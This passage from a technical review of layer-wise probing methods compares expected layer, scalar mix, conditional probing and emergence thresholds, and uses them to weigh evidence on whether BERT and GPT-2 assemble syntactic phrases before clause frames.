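Differently shaped curves can have the same expected layer. A class that makes its whole gain at layer 2 has an expected layer of 2, and so does a class that makes two thirds of its gain at layer 1 and the rest at layer 4. If micro edges followed the first pattern and macro edges the second, they would appear to be assembled in parallel, although they never improve at the same layer. To detect such differences, Tenney and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of gains is from an even spread over all layers (its Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform). In the four-layer model, this is 2 bits for the single jump and about 1.1 bits for the split gain.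 The divergence depends only on how concentrated the gains are, not on which layers they occur at, so it can supplement the expected layer but not replace it.

A second summary is the average layer, weighted by the learned weights of the scalar mix. Tenney and colleagues call this the centre of gravity. The two summaries can give quite different depths. In the 24-layer BERT-large, gains were highest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The centre of gravity is of little use for macro and micro edges, because a structural probe learns one set of weights for all pairs of words.

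### Late revision and the top-down hypothesis

The scalar mix's insensitivity to later losses is a particular problem for testing the top-down hypothesis, because changes inside phrases would come late. A model might form rough noun phrases at layer 1, disrupt them while it works out the clause frame, and then rebuild them. In the invented scores below, the mix simply keeps the best micro score so far:

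| Scores | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro, single layers | .50 | .80 | .60 | .70 | .85 | 2.3 |
| Micro, scalar mix | .50 | .80 | .80 | .80 | .85 | 1.4 |
| Macro, either method | .20 | .40 | .70 | .80 | .80 | 1.8 |

The model appears to work bottom-up when the scores come from the mix of layers, but top-down when they come from single layers. Neither label describes the whole process, but only the single-layer curve shows that the model rebuilt its phrases.

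Separate probes for each layer are therefore better for testing whether structure survives or changes. It is better to plot their scores than to convert them into an expected layer, because the formula gives unreliable results when scores fall from one layer to the next. For example, scores of .50, .70, .80, .70 and .60 give an expected layer of −3. Such falls occur in practice, since most models' single-layer UUAS peaks in the middle layers. Even cumulative scores can dip in the last layer or two, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to probes overfitting to distracting features.

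Averages can also hide revision in individual sentences, since one edge gained and another lost cancel out. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures single examples by their prediction depth, the earliest layer from which onward simple classifiers at every layer match the network's final answer. For syntax trees, the counterpart would be the earliest layer from which onward an edge appears in every tree. An edge that is readable at layer 1, lost at layer 2 and restored for good at layer 4 would have a depth of 4. However, one noisy tree near the top can raise an edge's depth by many layers, and an edge missing from the last tree has no depth. For models whose trees get worse towards the top, it would make more sense to stop at the layer with the best overall score.

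### The first layer to reach a threshold

Another option is to find the first layer at which a score gets most of the way to its peak. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, define this emergence layer as

$$\ell_{\text{em}}(r) = \min\{\ell : S(\ell) \ge c + r\,(S_{\max}-c)\}$$

where $c$ is the score expected by chance and $r$ is the required share of the improvement over chance, 80 percent by default. Once a curve has reached the threshold, later drops make no difference, so the measure works with single-layer probes. It is also easier to interpret than an average, because it names a layer at which the probe actually reaches a known score.

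The result depends on $r$, however. With the layer 0 score as the baseline $c$, the bottom-up curves from the first example give these layers:

| Required share of the gain | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 2 | 3 |
| 90 percent | 3 | 3 |

The order disappears at 90 percent. Kavuri and colleagues found the same difficulty with real data. They probed six language models for which misconception lies behind a wrong answer to a school maths question, and for whether an answer is correct. The misconception emerged first in all six models at thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 percent, but at 90 percent the order reversed in two of them, because their misconception curves kept rising until the last layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a 95 percent threshold, though to choose a layer for further work rather than to determine where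 a property emerges. An order that holds at only one threshold is weak evidence, so reporting results at several is useful.

The gap also depends on the baseline. If $c$ is a chance score of .10 instead of the layer 0 score, the 80 percent threshold puts micro edges at layer 1 and macro edges at layer 3, which doubles the gap. A score can also pass a threshold because of information in the words alone, without any processing by the network. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed threshold to identify the layer where confidence signals begin. In 12 of 24 model-task combinations, the probe at that layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt. For syntax, a comparable baseline is a tree that links every word to the next one.

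### Conditional probing

Subtracting the layer 0 score from a later layer's score isolates the effect of context only if the later layer has kept everything layer 0 contained. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical layer that breaks this assumption. The layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as with *stir*, which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on layer 0. The subtraction would then give a negative number, even though the layer had used context to work out the part of speech of ambiguous words.

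Their solution is to give the probe both layers and subtract what it can do with layer 0 alone:

$$\text{Score}\big([h^0; h^\ell]\big) - \text{Score}\big([h^0; 0]\big)$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros keep the input the same size. The later layer's score now reflects whatever that layer adds, and is not lowered by what it has dropped.

If the score is the negative log loss, the difference estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

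$$H_V(Y \mid h^0) - H_V(Y \mid h^0, h^\ell)$$

Here $Y$ is the property to predict, and $H_V$ is the lowest average log loss achievable by any probe in a chosen family $V$, such as linear probes. Restricting the family is essential because ordinary mutual information allows unlimited computation. By that measure, a code that gave every sentence its own number would contain as much information about syntax as BERT's vectors do.

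Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo and RoBERTa. In ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.99 bits of information about dependency labels (the grammatical relation between a word and its head) for the first contextual layer and 0.81 for the second. Conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87, narrowing the gap by about a quarter. In RoBERTa, most of the part-of-speech information that seemed to fade in the upper layers was already in layer 0, and the information added by context lasted much longer. The differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the results for names and sentiment did not change.

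None of these tasks involved rebuilding a tree, but the method carries over to structural probes. The distance between two words becomes

$$\lVert B_0(h_i^0-h_j^0) + B_\ell(h_i^\ell-h_j^\ell)\rVert^2$$

with one linear map for each layer. A scalar mix of the same two layers is a restricted version of this, in which both maps are multiples of a single matrix. Conditional probing is the better choice when macro and micro edges start from very different layer 0 scores and the question is how much a particular layer adds. Its result is in points or bits, so it would show a gain from .75 to .80 as the small gain it is. It still produces a whole curve for each class and does not by itself put the classes in order.

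### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, applied the same idea to neighbouring layers. They measured what layer $\ell$ adds to the layer just below it:

$$g_\ell = \text{Acc}\big([h^\ell; h^{\ell-1}]\big) - \text{Acc}\big(h^{\ell-1}\big)$$

They then set negative values to zero and divided each gain by the sum of all gains. The resulting shares add up to one, so tasks with different accuracies can be compared. An average layer weighted by these shares would always lie within the network, unlike the −3 above. But with losses set to zero, when a score goes up and down at random, every rise counts as new information and the falls are ignored.

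Kunz and Kuhlmann tried the measures on seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. One pair of tasks was to predict the position of a word's head (its parent in the tree) and of its head's head (its grandparent). For *The* in "The concert caused a major stir", these are *concert* and *caused*. The expected order was parents first. The averages over the seven models were:

| Measure | Parent | Grandparent |
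|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the largest gain over the previous layer | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of all gains made in layers 1 to 3 | 67% | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the middle of the network, but most of the improvement comes near the bottom. The expected order appears in the first and third rows but not in the second. It also varies between models. In the English model, the first three layers accounted for 79 percent of the gains for parents and 57 percent for grandparents, compared with 27 and 51 percent in the Hebrew model. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that such results are not robust, and they suspect that the features behind the large early gains are fairly shallow. The comparison is also only a rough guide to micro and macro edges, since it concerns height in the tree and the grandparent task requires two edges at once.

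Gains between neighbouring layers are most useful for finding where a model computes something new. They can mislead if information skips a layer and reappears, which the transformer's additive stream permits. They also miss losses, which Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest detecting by running the measure from the top down. Comparing a probe on both layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ with a probe on layer $\ell+1$ alone shows what the upper layer has lost. In the invented model that rebuilds its phrases, this check would show a loss of micro edges between layers 1 and 2.

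### What a study should report

A claim about order should come with the full curves for macro and micro edges, preferably from both single-layer and cumulative probes, since the two kinds of probe can support opposite conclusions. Publishing only summaries makes results hard to reuse. Graichen and colleagues found that of 25 articles with scores on BLiMP, a standard English grammar test, only 11 gave the scores by category, and they ask researchers to report complete data. An expected layer should be reported with the layer 0 score and the final score, so that readers can see how large a gain it summarises. Dependency lengths should be reported too, because Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) found in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that they alone can change the order of expected layers.

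*Derivational Probing* gives standard deviations over five random seeds, which capture only how much the result varies when researchers retrain the probe. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, can estimate how much the result depends on the choice of test sentences. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1,000 resamples to locate boundaries between groups of layers. For the lower boundary in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, the 95 percent interval runs from layer 2 to layer 24. For macro and micro edges, researchers should compute the difference between the two expected layers within each resample, because both scores come from the same trees and their errors are linked.

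Claiming a parallel result also requires a margin, set in advance, within which two values count as equal. *Derivational Probing* calls GPT-2's derivation parallel because its expected layers are "closely aligned", but it sets no margin. Half a layer might be reasonable for a 12-layer model, and one layer for a 24-layer model. With a margin of half a layer, a difference whose 95 percent interval runs from −0.1 to 0.4 supports parallel derivation. An interval from −0.6 to 1.0 leaves the question open, even though it includes zero, and one from 0.6 to 1.1 shows a real order.

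## The direct test on BERT and GPT-2

Someya and colleagues presented *Derivational Probing* at the CoNLL conference in Vienna in summer 2025. It appears to be the only published study that calculates separate expected layers for macro and micro edges.

### Four types of sentence

The sentences come from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their trees come from spaCy, an automatic parser. Someya and colleagues removed sentences that had relative clauses, clausal subjects, links the parser could not classify, or punctuation before the end. They grouped the rest by the relations between the main verb and its direct dependents, and kept the four groups that each made up more than 10 percent of the data. In the table, semicolons separate the phrases.

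| Dependents of the main verb | Example | Macro edges | Micro edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject, object | The concert caused a major stir. | caused–concert, caused–stir | The–concert; a–stir, major–stir |
| subject, prepositional phrase | The match ended in a goalless draw. | ended–match, ended–in | The–match; in–draw, a–draw, goalless–draw |
| subject, attribute | Her parents were music professors. | were–parents, were–professors | Her–parents; music–professors |
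| subject, prepositional phrase, object | The film received positive reviews from critics. | received–film, received–reviews, received–from | The–film; positive–reviews; from–critics |

A random sample of 50,000 sentences provided 40,000 for training the probes, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

These sentences may be even simpler than the term "single-clause" implies. Auxiliary verbs and adverbs can also depend directly on the main verb, so if the grouping required an exact match, it excluded "The concert had caused a major stir".

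The last example also shows that a sentence's group can depend on how the parser attaches a phrase. *From critics* could just as well attach to *reviews*, as in "reviews from critics were positive". If the parser chose that reading, the macro edge received–from would become the micro edge reviews–from, and the sentence would move to the first group.

Each phrase has its own expected layer, so the first type of sentence has three expected layers, one for the macro structure, one for the inside of the subject and one for the inside of the object. A single-pronoun subject has no inner edges, so it adds nothing to the micro score.

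### Four models and 380 probes

The main experiments use BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers). An appendix adds GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which match them in number of layers and vector size. Counting layer 0, the four models have 76 layers in total, and training a probe on each layer with five random seeds gives 380 probes. All the experiments in the article took about 120 hours of GPU time, so a small laboratory could repeat them or extend them to other models.

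An earlier Japanese version of *Derivational Probing*, from March 2025, gives the squared distance between word vectors, so the unsquared formula in the CoNLL article may be a notation error.

### Phrases before the clause frame in BERT

The overall UUAS levelled off around the middle layers in both BERT models, and it rose a little more slowly in BERT-large. In both models, the macro structure had a higher expected layer than any of the nine phrases in the four sentence types. Someya and colleagues conclude that BERT builds syntactic structure bottom-up. The nine comparisons in each model are not independent, though, because the same probes produced all the scores.

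The size of the gap is less clear, because the article shows the expected layers only in charts and doesn't give the number of layers between macro and micro structure. Getting exact figures would require rerunning the code.

According to the text, expected layers are only slightly higher in BERT-large than in BERT-base. Since BERT-large has twice as many layers, its syntax becomes readable proportionally earlier. If assembly took up a fixed share of the network, the values would roughly double. The result fits better with a process that needs a certain number of steps, regardless of the network's depth. It therefore makes sense to give expected layers both as layer numbers and as fractions of the total when comparing models of different depths.

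Someya and colleagues also write that BERT gradually integrates the phrases into the macro structure. The expected layers don't establish this, because they would look the same if BERT worked out phrases and clause frames by two separate processes, one of which takes longer. Integration would mean that the upper layers rely on the finished phrases when they link nouns to the verb. One could test this by removing the information about noun phrases at a low layer and checking whether the macro edges still appear at the same layers.

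### Nearly equal values in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small and medium, the expected layers for macro and micro structure are nearly the same. This difference from BERT doesn't seem to come from the overall quality curve, which levels off around the middle layers in both model families. In the Japanese version, GPT-2 small follows much the same curve as BERT-base, and BERT-large improves somewhat more gradually than GPT-2 medium.

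Someya and colleagues became more cautious about this result between the two versions. In the Japanese version, they present BERT and GPT-2 side by side and conclude without reservation that GPT-2 builds local and global structure in parallel. In the CoNLL version, they move GPT-2 to the appendix and warn that the method cannot trace how an autoregressive model derives structure from word to word. In its limitations section, they describe only the two BERT models as tested.

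The CoNLL version also suggests that BERT's order comes from its access to context on both sides, which "supports" bottom-up construction. This is plausible, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of two-sided context, because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in training text, training task and several details of architecture.

### A parallel order or an effect of the mask

The equal values for GPT-2 may mean that the model develops phrases and clause frames together. They may instead come from the left-to-right mask, which keeps each word from receiving information from later words, so only *caused* can carry its link to *concert*.

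But the mask restricts micro edges in the same way, since the link between *concert* and *The* has to be encoded in *concert* alone. To close the gap between the two classes, the mask would have to restrict micro edges more than macro edges.

English word order gives a reason to expect this. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, point out that most of the attention heads identified as syntactic in earlier work on BERT attend from a dependent to its syntactic head. In "The concert", such an attention head lets *The* attend to *concert*. GPT-2's mask prevents this when the dependent comes first, as articles and adjectives do in English. In the four example sentences, the mask blocks attention from dependent to head for 10 of the 12 micro edges, but for only 4 of the 9 macro edges, which are the four subjects. Objects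 and prepositional phrases follow the verb, so they can attend to it.

If BERT's early phrases depend on this route, phrases lose most of their head start in GPT-2. GPT-2 can still link the words by having the noun attend back to its article, but that may take more layers.

The mask also concentrates several edges in one vector. In "The concert caused a major stir", the vector of *stir* has to carry one macro edge, caused–stir, and two micro edges, a–stir and major–stir. The mask determines which word's vector can hold an edge but not the layer at which the edge becomes readable, so a–stir could become readable at layer 2 and caused–stir at layer 5.

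The two readings are therefore compatible, since GPT-2 may really assemble English in parallel, and the mask may be the reason. If so, the result depends on English word order as well as on the model. In a language that puts the verb first and adjectives after their nouns, more dependents could attend to their heads, and an autoregressive model might show a bottom-up order.

A more technical explanation is that GPT-2's word vectors grow longer in the upper layers, while BERT rescales its vectors at every layer. Vigneaux and colleagues tested whether this affects structural probes and found almost no difference: GPT-2's best UUAS was .7755 with the raw vectors and .7741 with rescaled ones. But they probed only one point in the network at a time. Vector length could matter more in a scalar mix, where longer vectors have more influence unless the learned weights compensate.

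The cleanest test of the mask's effect would be to train two small models that differ only in the mask. An easier check would use the existing GPT-2 probes and split both classes of edge by whether the dependent comes before or after its head. The dependent comes second in micro edges such as in–draw and from–critics, and in macro edges such as caused–stir. If the micro edges in this subset emerged clearly earlier than the macro edges, while the full set showed no gap, the mask would be the likely explanation.

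### Incomplete parses, word by word

In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) had already developed probes that trace GPT-2's syntax tree word by word.

They began with the ordinary structural probe and found that GPT-2 yields trees almost as good as those from masked language models of similar size. For GPT-2 XL, the predicted distances correlated with the true ones at .85, the same as for BERT-base, which is less than a tenth its size. The causal mask evidently doesn't stop a model from encoding whole trees.

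One of their examples shows how this is possible. In "Even though the band left the party went on", *the party* first looks like the object of *left*, and the tree from GPT-2's vectors links the two words. The next word, *went*, shows that *party* is its subject. GPT-2 can no longer change the vectors of *left* or *party*, but it gives *went* a vector that lies between them. Left–party is now the longest link among the three words, so the minimum spanning tree drops it, even though neither word's vector has changed.

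A study that scores only complete sentences misses such revisions. The link between *left* and *party* may be readable from a low layer upward while it is still the best guess, but it doesn't count toward the score once the sentence is complete.

The distance probe has another weakness with unfinished sentences. A spanning tree attaches every word to something, so it cannot represent a word that is still waiting for its head. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the moves of an arc-standard parser. For the example sentence, the correct moves are:

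| Latest word | Links made before the next word | Words left on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| The | none | The |
| concert | The–concert | concert |
| caused | caused–concert | caused |
| a | none | caused, a |
| major | none | caused, a, major |
| stir | major–stir, a–stir, caused–stir | caused |

After *major*, the parser simply leaves *a* and *major* open.

Eisape and colleagues compared three probes, each based on a different idea of how GPT-2 might store an incomplete parse:

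- The geometric probe uses the distances and depths from Hewitt and Manning's method. If the top two words on the stack are far apart, it brings in the next word. If they are close, it links them and makes the deeper word the dependent.
- The second probe feeds the vectors of the top two words into a small neural network, which chooses the move.
- The third has no stack. It looks at the vectors of all the words so far, together with the moves already made.

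Eisape and colleagues trained the probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, and at test time kept up to ten candidate parses after each word. The second probe built better trees than the geometric one. The third was best at predicting single moves but built worse trees than the second. They take this as evidence that GPT-2 represents syntax in a stack-like form, though not necessarily through distances. The comparison is somewhat indirect because the parser supplies the stack for the first two probes, so they don't have to extract one from GPT-2.

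They also shifted GPT-2's vectors towards one parse or the other, before the disambiguating word, and measured the effect on its predictions. In GPT-2 small, the effect was strongest at layer 2. Pushing the vectors towards the reading in which *left* has no object made matching continuations such as "went on" about eight times as likely on average. (The article also gives this effect as 3 nats, but that would be a twentyfold increase, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Information about a verb and its possible object therefore seems to matter quite low in the network. But GPT-2 may not complete the link at layer 2, since a change made there can still affect all the later layers.

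Eisape and colleagues did not compare macro with micro edges, but a researcher could do so by training their second probe on every layer of GPT-2 and recording the lowest layer at which it predicts each correct edge. The micro edge The–concert and the macro edge caused–concert would be an especially fair comparison, because both join neighbouring words and in both the dependent comes first. If the probe still predicted The–concert at a lower layer than caused–concert, GPT-2 would show a bottom-up order that the mask had not hidden.

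### Beyond short English sentences and small models

Someya and colleagues tested only English, and none of their models has more than about 350 million parameters. They note that the bottom-up result may not hold for larger models or other languages, and that the probes may pick up cues from word meaning. The trees also contain whatever errors spaCy made.

Single-clause sentences also cannot show whether BERT builds clause frames late because verbs are hard to link to their dependents or because it builds strictly upward, since the clause frame is always the top of the tree. In a sentence with two clauses, such as "Critics said that the concert caused a major stir", the main verb is *said*, so caused–concert becomes a micro edge but still belongs to a clause frame. If the difficulty is linking verbs to their dependents, caused–concert should become readable about as late as before. If BERT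 builds strictly upward, the frame around *caused* should come before the frame around *said*.

No replication of the macro–micro comparison appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest extension is by Vigneaux and colleagues, who trained structural probes across the layers of three masked models (BERT-base and the newer DeBERTa and ModernBERT) and two autoregressive models (GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). They used newspaper sentences and scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately.

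In both BERT-base and GPT-2, the tree was most accurate in layer 8 of 12, between attention and the feedforward network. In GPT-J, it was most accurate after layer 8 of 28. The different orders that Someya and colleagues found in BERT and GPT-2 therefore don't reflect a difference in where the whole tree is most readable.

Vigneaux and colleagues say that their results support bottom-up derivation in BERT, because deeper layers are better at recovering links between distant words. This is only indirect support, because macro edges are longer on average and an effect of length alone would produce the same pattern. The study reports no expected layers, and its scores for relations don't correspond to the two classes, because newspaper sentences often have several clauses and the subject of a subordinate clause gets the same label as the subject of the main clause. The study also used only one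 probe for each point in each model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. In all five models, the curves for subjects and direct objects ran close together, which gives some justification for treating them as a single macro class.

Other recent studies cover larger models but don't score parts of the tree separately. Agarwal and colleagues scored whole trees. They also trained a probe to predict the head of each word, and for most models this probe also did best in the first half of the network. Diego-Simón and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B only at layer 16, so their results can't show the order in which structure is built across layers.

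Chen and Chin trained probes on each layer of 13 autoregressive models, using hand-checked trees of English web text. These probes are the closest existing material for a larger test. Scoring them separately on main-clause edges and on edges inside phrases would show whether GPT-2's near-equal values also occur in models many times its size.

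## Other evidence from phrases, clauses and tasks

The bottom-up result for BERT is consistent with older studies, which found that simple linguistic information becomes readable in lower layers and complex information in higher ones. But most of those studies compared different tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and working out which expressions refer to the same person, whereas the three hypotheses concern parts of a single tree. The order of tasks can't settle the order of macro and micro edges, because a model could make all its syntax readable before any of its semantics and still assemble that syntax top-down.

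### Labels higher up the tree

An early study, *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018), did compare parts of a tree. The researchers trained small classifiers on each layer of four networks to predict a word's part of speech and the labels of the three constituents above it: its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. For *stir* in "The concert caused a major stir", these constituents are the noun phrase *a major stir*, the verb phrase *caused a major stir* and the whole sentence.

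The networks used an older, recurrent design, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. Their training tasks were dependency parsing, semantic role labelling (who did what to whom), translation and language modelling. In the networks trained on the first three tasks, labels higher in the syntax tree were most readable at deeper layers. For example, accuracy in the semantic-role network peaked at layer 1 for parts of speech, layer 2 for parents, and layer 3 for grandparents and great-grandparents.

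In the language model, which matters most here, all four labels peaked at layer 2. The accuracies (in percent) still show an order:

| Label | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Share of gain made at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 65 |
| Parent | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 54 |
| Grandparent | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 | 39 |
| Great-grandparent | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 21 |

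The last column shows the gain at layer 1 as a share of the total gain from layer 0 to the peak. The higher a label is in the tree, the more of its improvement comes only at layer 2. The same calculation gives a similar order in the other three networks, except that parents and grandparents are tied in the parser.

This is bottom-up evidence about parts of a tree, but the parts don't exactly match macro and micro structure, because they are defined by their height above a word. The grandparent of *concert* is the whole sentence, while the great-grandparent of a word deep inside a long subject may still be part of that subject. The classifiers also only had to name a constituent, not find where it begins and ends.

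In a separate test, Blevins and colleagues used a classifier to predict whether two words share a dependency edge. For the language model, accuracy rose from 62 percent at layer 0 to 80 percent at layer 3, and guessing would give 50 percent. The best layer for edges was therefore above the best layer for all four labels, but the test pooled every kind of edge.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to transformers. A recurrent layer passes information along the whole sentence, so one word can influence a distant one within a single layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann's comparison of parents and grandparents is the nearest equivalent for BERT. There, the lowest layers also supplied a larger share of the gains for parents than for grandparents, but the difference was much smaller.

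### From parts of speech to coreference

Tenney and colleagues studied the same question in BERT, using a wider set of eight tasks. They found that the tasks' expected layers roughly followed the order of steps in a traditional language-processing program: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and finally coreference, the task of deciding which expressions refer to the same thing.

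It is tempting to read "constituents before dependencies" as "phrases before the links between them". The design of the tasks rules this out. In each task, the probe receives one or two stretches of text and only has to label them. For the example sentence, the constituent task would include these items:

- *The concert* → noun phrase
- *caused a major stir* → verb phrase
- the whole sentence → sentence

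The dependency task would include both The–concert and caused–concert. Both tasks therefore mix small and large units, and neither requires the probe to identify which words belong together.

Semantic roles are closer to the clause frame. The items for this sentence would pair *caused* with *The concert* (the cause) and with *a major stir* (the thing caused). These pairs are the two macro edges with a different kind of label. Their late position in the sequence would fit bottom-up assembly, but it could equally mean that roles are harder to label than phrases, since the probe needs information about the verb's meaning.

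The published study thus provides evidence only about the order of tasks, and even that order is open to question because some tasks involve longer stretches of context than others. The same probes could provide more evidence if someone sorted the constituent items by height, or separated dependency items that involve the main verb from those inside a phrase, because each group would then have its own expected layer.

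### Corrections in single sentences

Averages over a test set can't show whether every sentence goes through the steps in the same order, so Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' predictions for individual sentences through the 12 layers of BERT-base. Two of their examples went in opposite directions.

The first begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". *Smoked* is sports slang for beating an opponent easily, so *toronto* is a team. By layer 2 or 3, the probe for semantic roles had labelled *toronto* as the thing smoked. The probe for named entities first classified it as a place and switched to an organisation between layers 3 and 7. The probes therefore identified the word's role in the clause before its correct category.

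The second begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", and the predictions for it changed in the traditional order, from simple to complex. The probe first labelled *today* as an ordinary noun and a date. Between layers 3 and 5, the part-of-speech prediction changed to a proper noun, as if *China Today* were the name of a broadcaster. The entity type changed from date to organisation at layers 4 to 5, and at layers 6 to 9 the probe began to label the phrase as the one doing the blacking out.

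Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions. The Toronto example is some evidence of top-down correction, but the timing alone doesn't show that the role caused the entity type to change. *Smoked* and *playoffs* could have influenced both predictions separately, with the entity type taking longer. Each layer also has its own separately trained probe, so a borderline prediction can flip even when BERT's representations change little.

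Neither example involves a syntax tree. The labels change in both, but the links between words may have stayed the same throughout. A study of edges could look for similar changes by extracting a tree from each layer and counting how often a micro edge changes after the macro edges are in place. It would also need to count how often a macro edge changes after the micro edges are in place, because noisy probes will produce some of each, and two hand-picked sentences can't show which is more common.

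### Phrases and clauses in the same model

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) is best known for dividing BERT into surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. That division is about tasks, but some of the paper's experiments concern small phrases and others concern whole clauses, all in the same 12-layer model. Together they offer an indirect view of micro and macro structure.

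They took 3,000 short phrases with labels such as noun phrase or verb phrase, and 500 stretches of text that were not phrases. They represented each by the vectors of its first and last words and used an algorithm to sort them into ten clusters without using the labels. Then they measured how well the clusters matched the labels, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

For clauses, they trained a classifier to predict the sequence of constituents directly below the sentence node. In "The concert caused a major stir." these are a noun phrase, a verb phrase and the full stop. In another test, they hid a verb and used the vector in its place to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. When the hidden verb is the main verb, the answer depends on its relation to the subject, which is a macro relation. The test is harder when the words between the subject and the verb include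 attractors, nouns whose number differs from the subject's, like *cabinet* in "the keys to the cabinet are".

| Layer | Match of phrase clusters | Top constituents (%) | Verb number, no attractor (%) | Verb number, one attractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .38 | 63.6 | 90.9 | 40.4 |
| 3 | .35 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 47.1 |
| 5 | .24 | 81.3 | 95.0 | 63.1 |
| 7 | .19 | 84.1 | 95.5 | 72.4 |
| 8 | .16 | 84.0 | 95.7 | 75.7 |
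| 12 | .19 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 62.8 |

Phrase types are clearest in the bottom layers, and the outline of the sentence is clearest around layer 7. Accuracy on the outline rises most between layers 4 and 5, by ten points. Read this way, the table looks like bottom-up assembly.

The phrase column is weaker evidence than it seems. Clustering finds the most prominent differences between vectors, so a falling score means that phrase type has become less prominent, but a trained probe might still recover it accurately. The score at layer 1 may also depend heavily on the words themselves, since a phrase that starts with *the* is nearly always a noun phrase. A score for layer 0 would show how much, but Jawahar and colleagues don't give one.

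The two columns on verb number show that a single macro relation can have very different curves. When no attractor intervenes and the subject is on average 1.5 words away, accuracy is already 91 percent at layer 1. With one attractor and an average distance of 5.2 words, layer 1 accuracy is only 40 percent, which is below chance. The classifier seems to predict the number of the nearest noun there, but several layers later it mostly predicts the number of the subject, so the information at the verb's position has become useful instead of misleading. With four attractors, even the best layer reaches only 49 percent.

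Jawahar and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct BERT's sentence vector from the words' input embeddings, with each word tagged for its position. In some versions the position was counted from the left or the right of the sentence, and in another it was the word's place in the constituent tree. The tree version was no better than the best of the others at layers 1 to 4, but it had the smallest error at every layer from 5 upward. This agrees with the jump in top constituents at layer 5 and suggests that the tree as a whole starts to shape the sentence vector at about that depth, though it doesn't show which part of the tree is responsible.

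### How firm is the sequence of tasks?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, put both sets of results through statistical tests. They began with the ten sentence-level tasks behind the surface–syntax–semantics division. These are the layers with the best scores:

| Level | Best layer for each task |
|---|---|
| Surface | 3, 4 |
| Syntactic | 6, 7, 9 |
| Semantic | 6, 7, 9, 9, 12 |

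The surface tasks are clearly separate, but the other two groups overlap almost completely. The rank correlation between a task's level and its best layer (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation) was .60 for all ten tasks and .27 without the surface tasks. Some of the best layers were also only slightly better than others. For predicting tense, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

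The division into levels is debatable. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that three of the five "semantic" tasks (tense, subject number and object number) are arguably syntactic or morphological. If so, the overlap arises partly because some syntactic tasks are being compared with other syntactic tasks.

The sequence in Tenney and colleagues' study matched the traditional order more closely, with a correlation of .93 between the eight tasks' expected layers and their traditional order, which is very unlikely to be chance. Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer as a measure. In the 24-layer BERT-large, six of the eight tasks made their largest gain at layer 1, and the other two made theirs by layer 4. The most semantic tasks had high expected layers because their remaining gains were small and spread across the network.

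In an extreme case, a task that gains equally at all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, although nothing special happens in the middle of the network. Niu and colleagues therefore consider the data equally consistent with a parallel arrangement, in which all the layers carry every level of information and semantics is just spread more evenly.

The same ambiguity affects macro and micro edges. A late expected layer for macro edges can mean that they start to improve late, or that they start together with micro edges and take longer to finish. Only the first really fits the idea that phrases are built before the clause frame. We can distinguish these cases by comparing emergence layers at several thresholds. If both classes reach a quarter of their total gain at the same layer and differ only in when they reach three quarters, "bottom-up" is misleading.

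Another objection is that layer numbers are only ranks. The step from layer 5 to layer 6 may not be as large as the step from layer 1 to layer 2, so averaging the numbers is questionable. However, if micro edges have reached at least as large a share of their total gain as macro edges at every layer, and a larger share at some layer, then their average is lower however the layers are spaced. This is true of the invented bottom-up curves used earlier to explain the expected layer, where micro edges have reached 57, 86 and 100 percent of their gain by layers 1, 2 and 3, compared with 17, 50 and 92 percent for macro edges. If the two curves cross, the order of the averages depends on the spacing and is much less secure.

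### A probe that chooses layers and words

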